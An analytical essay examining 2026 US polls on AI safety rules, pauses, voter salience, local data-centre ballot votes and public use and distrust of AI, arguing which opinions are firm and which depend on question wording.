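Small personal costs can change poll answers a great deal. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. No pollster cited here has asked about AI safety rules with a similar cost attached. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development, but that wouldn't noticeably raise most people's next bill.

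### Polls paid for by campaign groups

Safety advocates have an interest in finding that the public agrees with them, but their polls don't always produce higher numbers than independent ones.

| Subject | Campaign group's poll | Independent poll |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | 78% choose mandatory standards over no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 86% support independent standards even if AI develops more slowly (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
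| Stopping until AI is safe | Almost two-thirds support an immediate pause (Bryson Gillette) | 30% want to stop and 47% to slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| Who should be in charge | 62% choose government over companies (AI Policy Institute) | 61% choose some part of government (Balara) |

The two polls found very different levels of support for stopping AI development. Bryson Gillette asked about each approach separately, so people could support a pause along with several milder measures. Quinnipiac had respondents choose one answer, and many who might have accepted a pause chose slowing down instead.

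The Future of Life Institute also gave people information before asking for their views in its poll. It described "superhuman AI" in detail, told them that many researchers thought it could arrive within weeks or months of expert-level AI, and asked them to assess lists of benefits and risks. After this, 64% were "not bought in" to developing it under current conditions. That group combines the 30% who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. The description mentioned arguments on both sides, and it is reasonable to give people some information about an unfamiliar subject. But the result shows the views of people who had just read the institute's account of superhuman AI, and most Americans will never read it.

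One of the poll's scales was confusing too. Respondents rated the potential extinction of humanity as a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad one. Some may have considered extinction too unlikely to matter, but others may have chosen "very bad" because they were rating extinction itself rather than the reason.

A pollster's sympathies don't always push up the support it finds. Rethink Priorities, which has close ties to effective altruism, worried that YouGov's questions about the 2023 pause letter had encouraged people to say yes. In its own poll, it therefore wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, rather than the more than 1,000 mentioned in one version of YouGov's question, and added that others disagreed. It found 51% support for a pause, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. Polls paid for by AI companies or by opponents of regulation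 would make a useful comparison, but they are hard to find.

### How much AI matters to voters

How much a sincere opinion affects someone's vote depends on the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to them compared with other issues. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

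These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make almost no difference to how high people rank it as a political issue. The figures also imply that most of the voters who gave AI a high priority did so for some other reason.

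The best way to measure how much an issue is on people's minds is to ask an open-ended question, because a list can remind people of issues they would not have thought of. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, when people were asked to name the country's most important problem, 29% named the government or its leadership and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that in late October, seven weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. AI was not among the top issues either time, though it could have risen a long way without reaching the top.

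Issues can also quickly become more important to voters. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at *The Argument*, compares AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

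### The data centre votes

By November, data centres had become an election issue in many places. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development.

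These votes are better evidence of firm opinions than a poll is, because a town that bans data centres gives up whatever jobs and tax revenue they would have brought. The votes also help explain why polls conflict. Early in the year, Politico found more support than opposition, with about a third of people on neither side. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Politico's own follow-up questions suggest a reason for the difference, since support fell sharply once people thought about their bills, and local campaigns repeatedly reminded them of those bills.

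The towns that voted were not typical of the country, however. More than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions, which means many of the votes were held in places where people had already organised against a project.

Voters' objections were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney adds pollution and water use, and quotes Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, as saying that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. In Texas, Democrats campaigned against public subsidies. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the projected cost of the state's tax exemption for data centres at $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters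 resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

Local votes against data centres are weak evidence of public concern about existential risk. Some people probably voted against a data centre because they fear superintelligence, but their ballots look the same as those of neighbours who fear a higher electricity bill. A local ban is also a poor way to prevent extinction, since the company can build in another town. Data centres also run video streaming and social media, so some voters may not have been thinking about AI at all. Pollsters could find out how many were by asking voters in these towns to give their main reason in their own words.

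### Using AI without trusting it

Americans are using AI more but still distrust it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. A Fox News poll found that the share of voters using AI at least monthly rose six points in the second half of 2025, to 48%. In the same poll, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

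Many people who distrust AI also use it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% of respondents trusted AI hardly ever or only some of the time (Texas Scorecard, 2026), and 51% used it to research topics, so at least 27% of adults must do both. These polls don't follow the same people over time, so they can't show exactly how many distrustful people have started using AI.

People can use a chatbot to plan a holiday and still refuse to let one decide whether they get a loan, so using AI doesn't prove that their distrust is only talk. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), most people wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool had proved more accurate. That is a strong preference, because it could mean accepting a worse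 diagnosis.

Using AI is also weak evidence of whether a person fears extinction. Someone who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool without noticeably slowing the development of superintelligence, just as a driver who wants stricter pollution rules can't clean the air by selling one car. Some people who avoid AI do dislike it, though that may not be why they avoid it. YouGov (2026) found that in March, 62% of those who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults.

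### Which opinions hold up

Support for binding safety rules is the firmest of these opinions. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, always far ahead of the opposition. Independent pollsters found similar or larger majorities even when they mentioned slower development or competition with China. The wish to keep humans in charge of important decisions is also firm.

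National figures can stay steady even when people change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing the answers each member of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel gave earlier and later in 2026 would show how many changed their minds.

Opinions are much less firm on how likely extinction is and on whether to stop AI development or only slow it. Answers shift by tens of percentage points depending on the wording of the question and the alternatives offered. Senator Bernie Sanders can fairly say that most Americans want stricter rules for AI companies. He has much less evidence that they would choose his pause over strict safety standards, and little evidence that many would vote for a candidate because of it.
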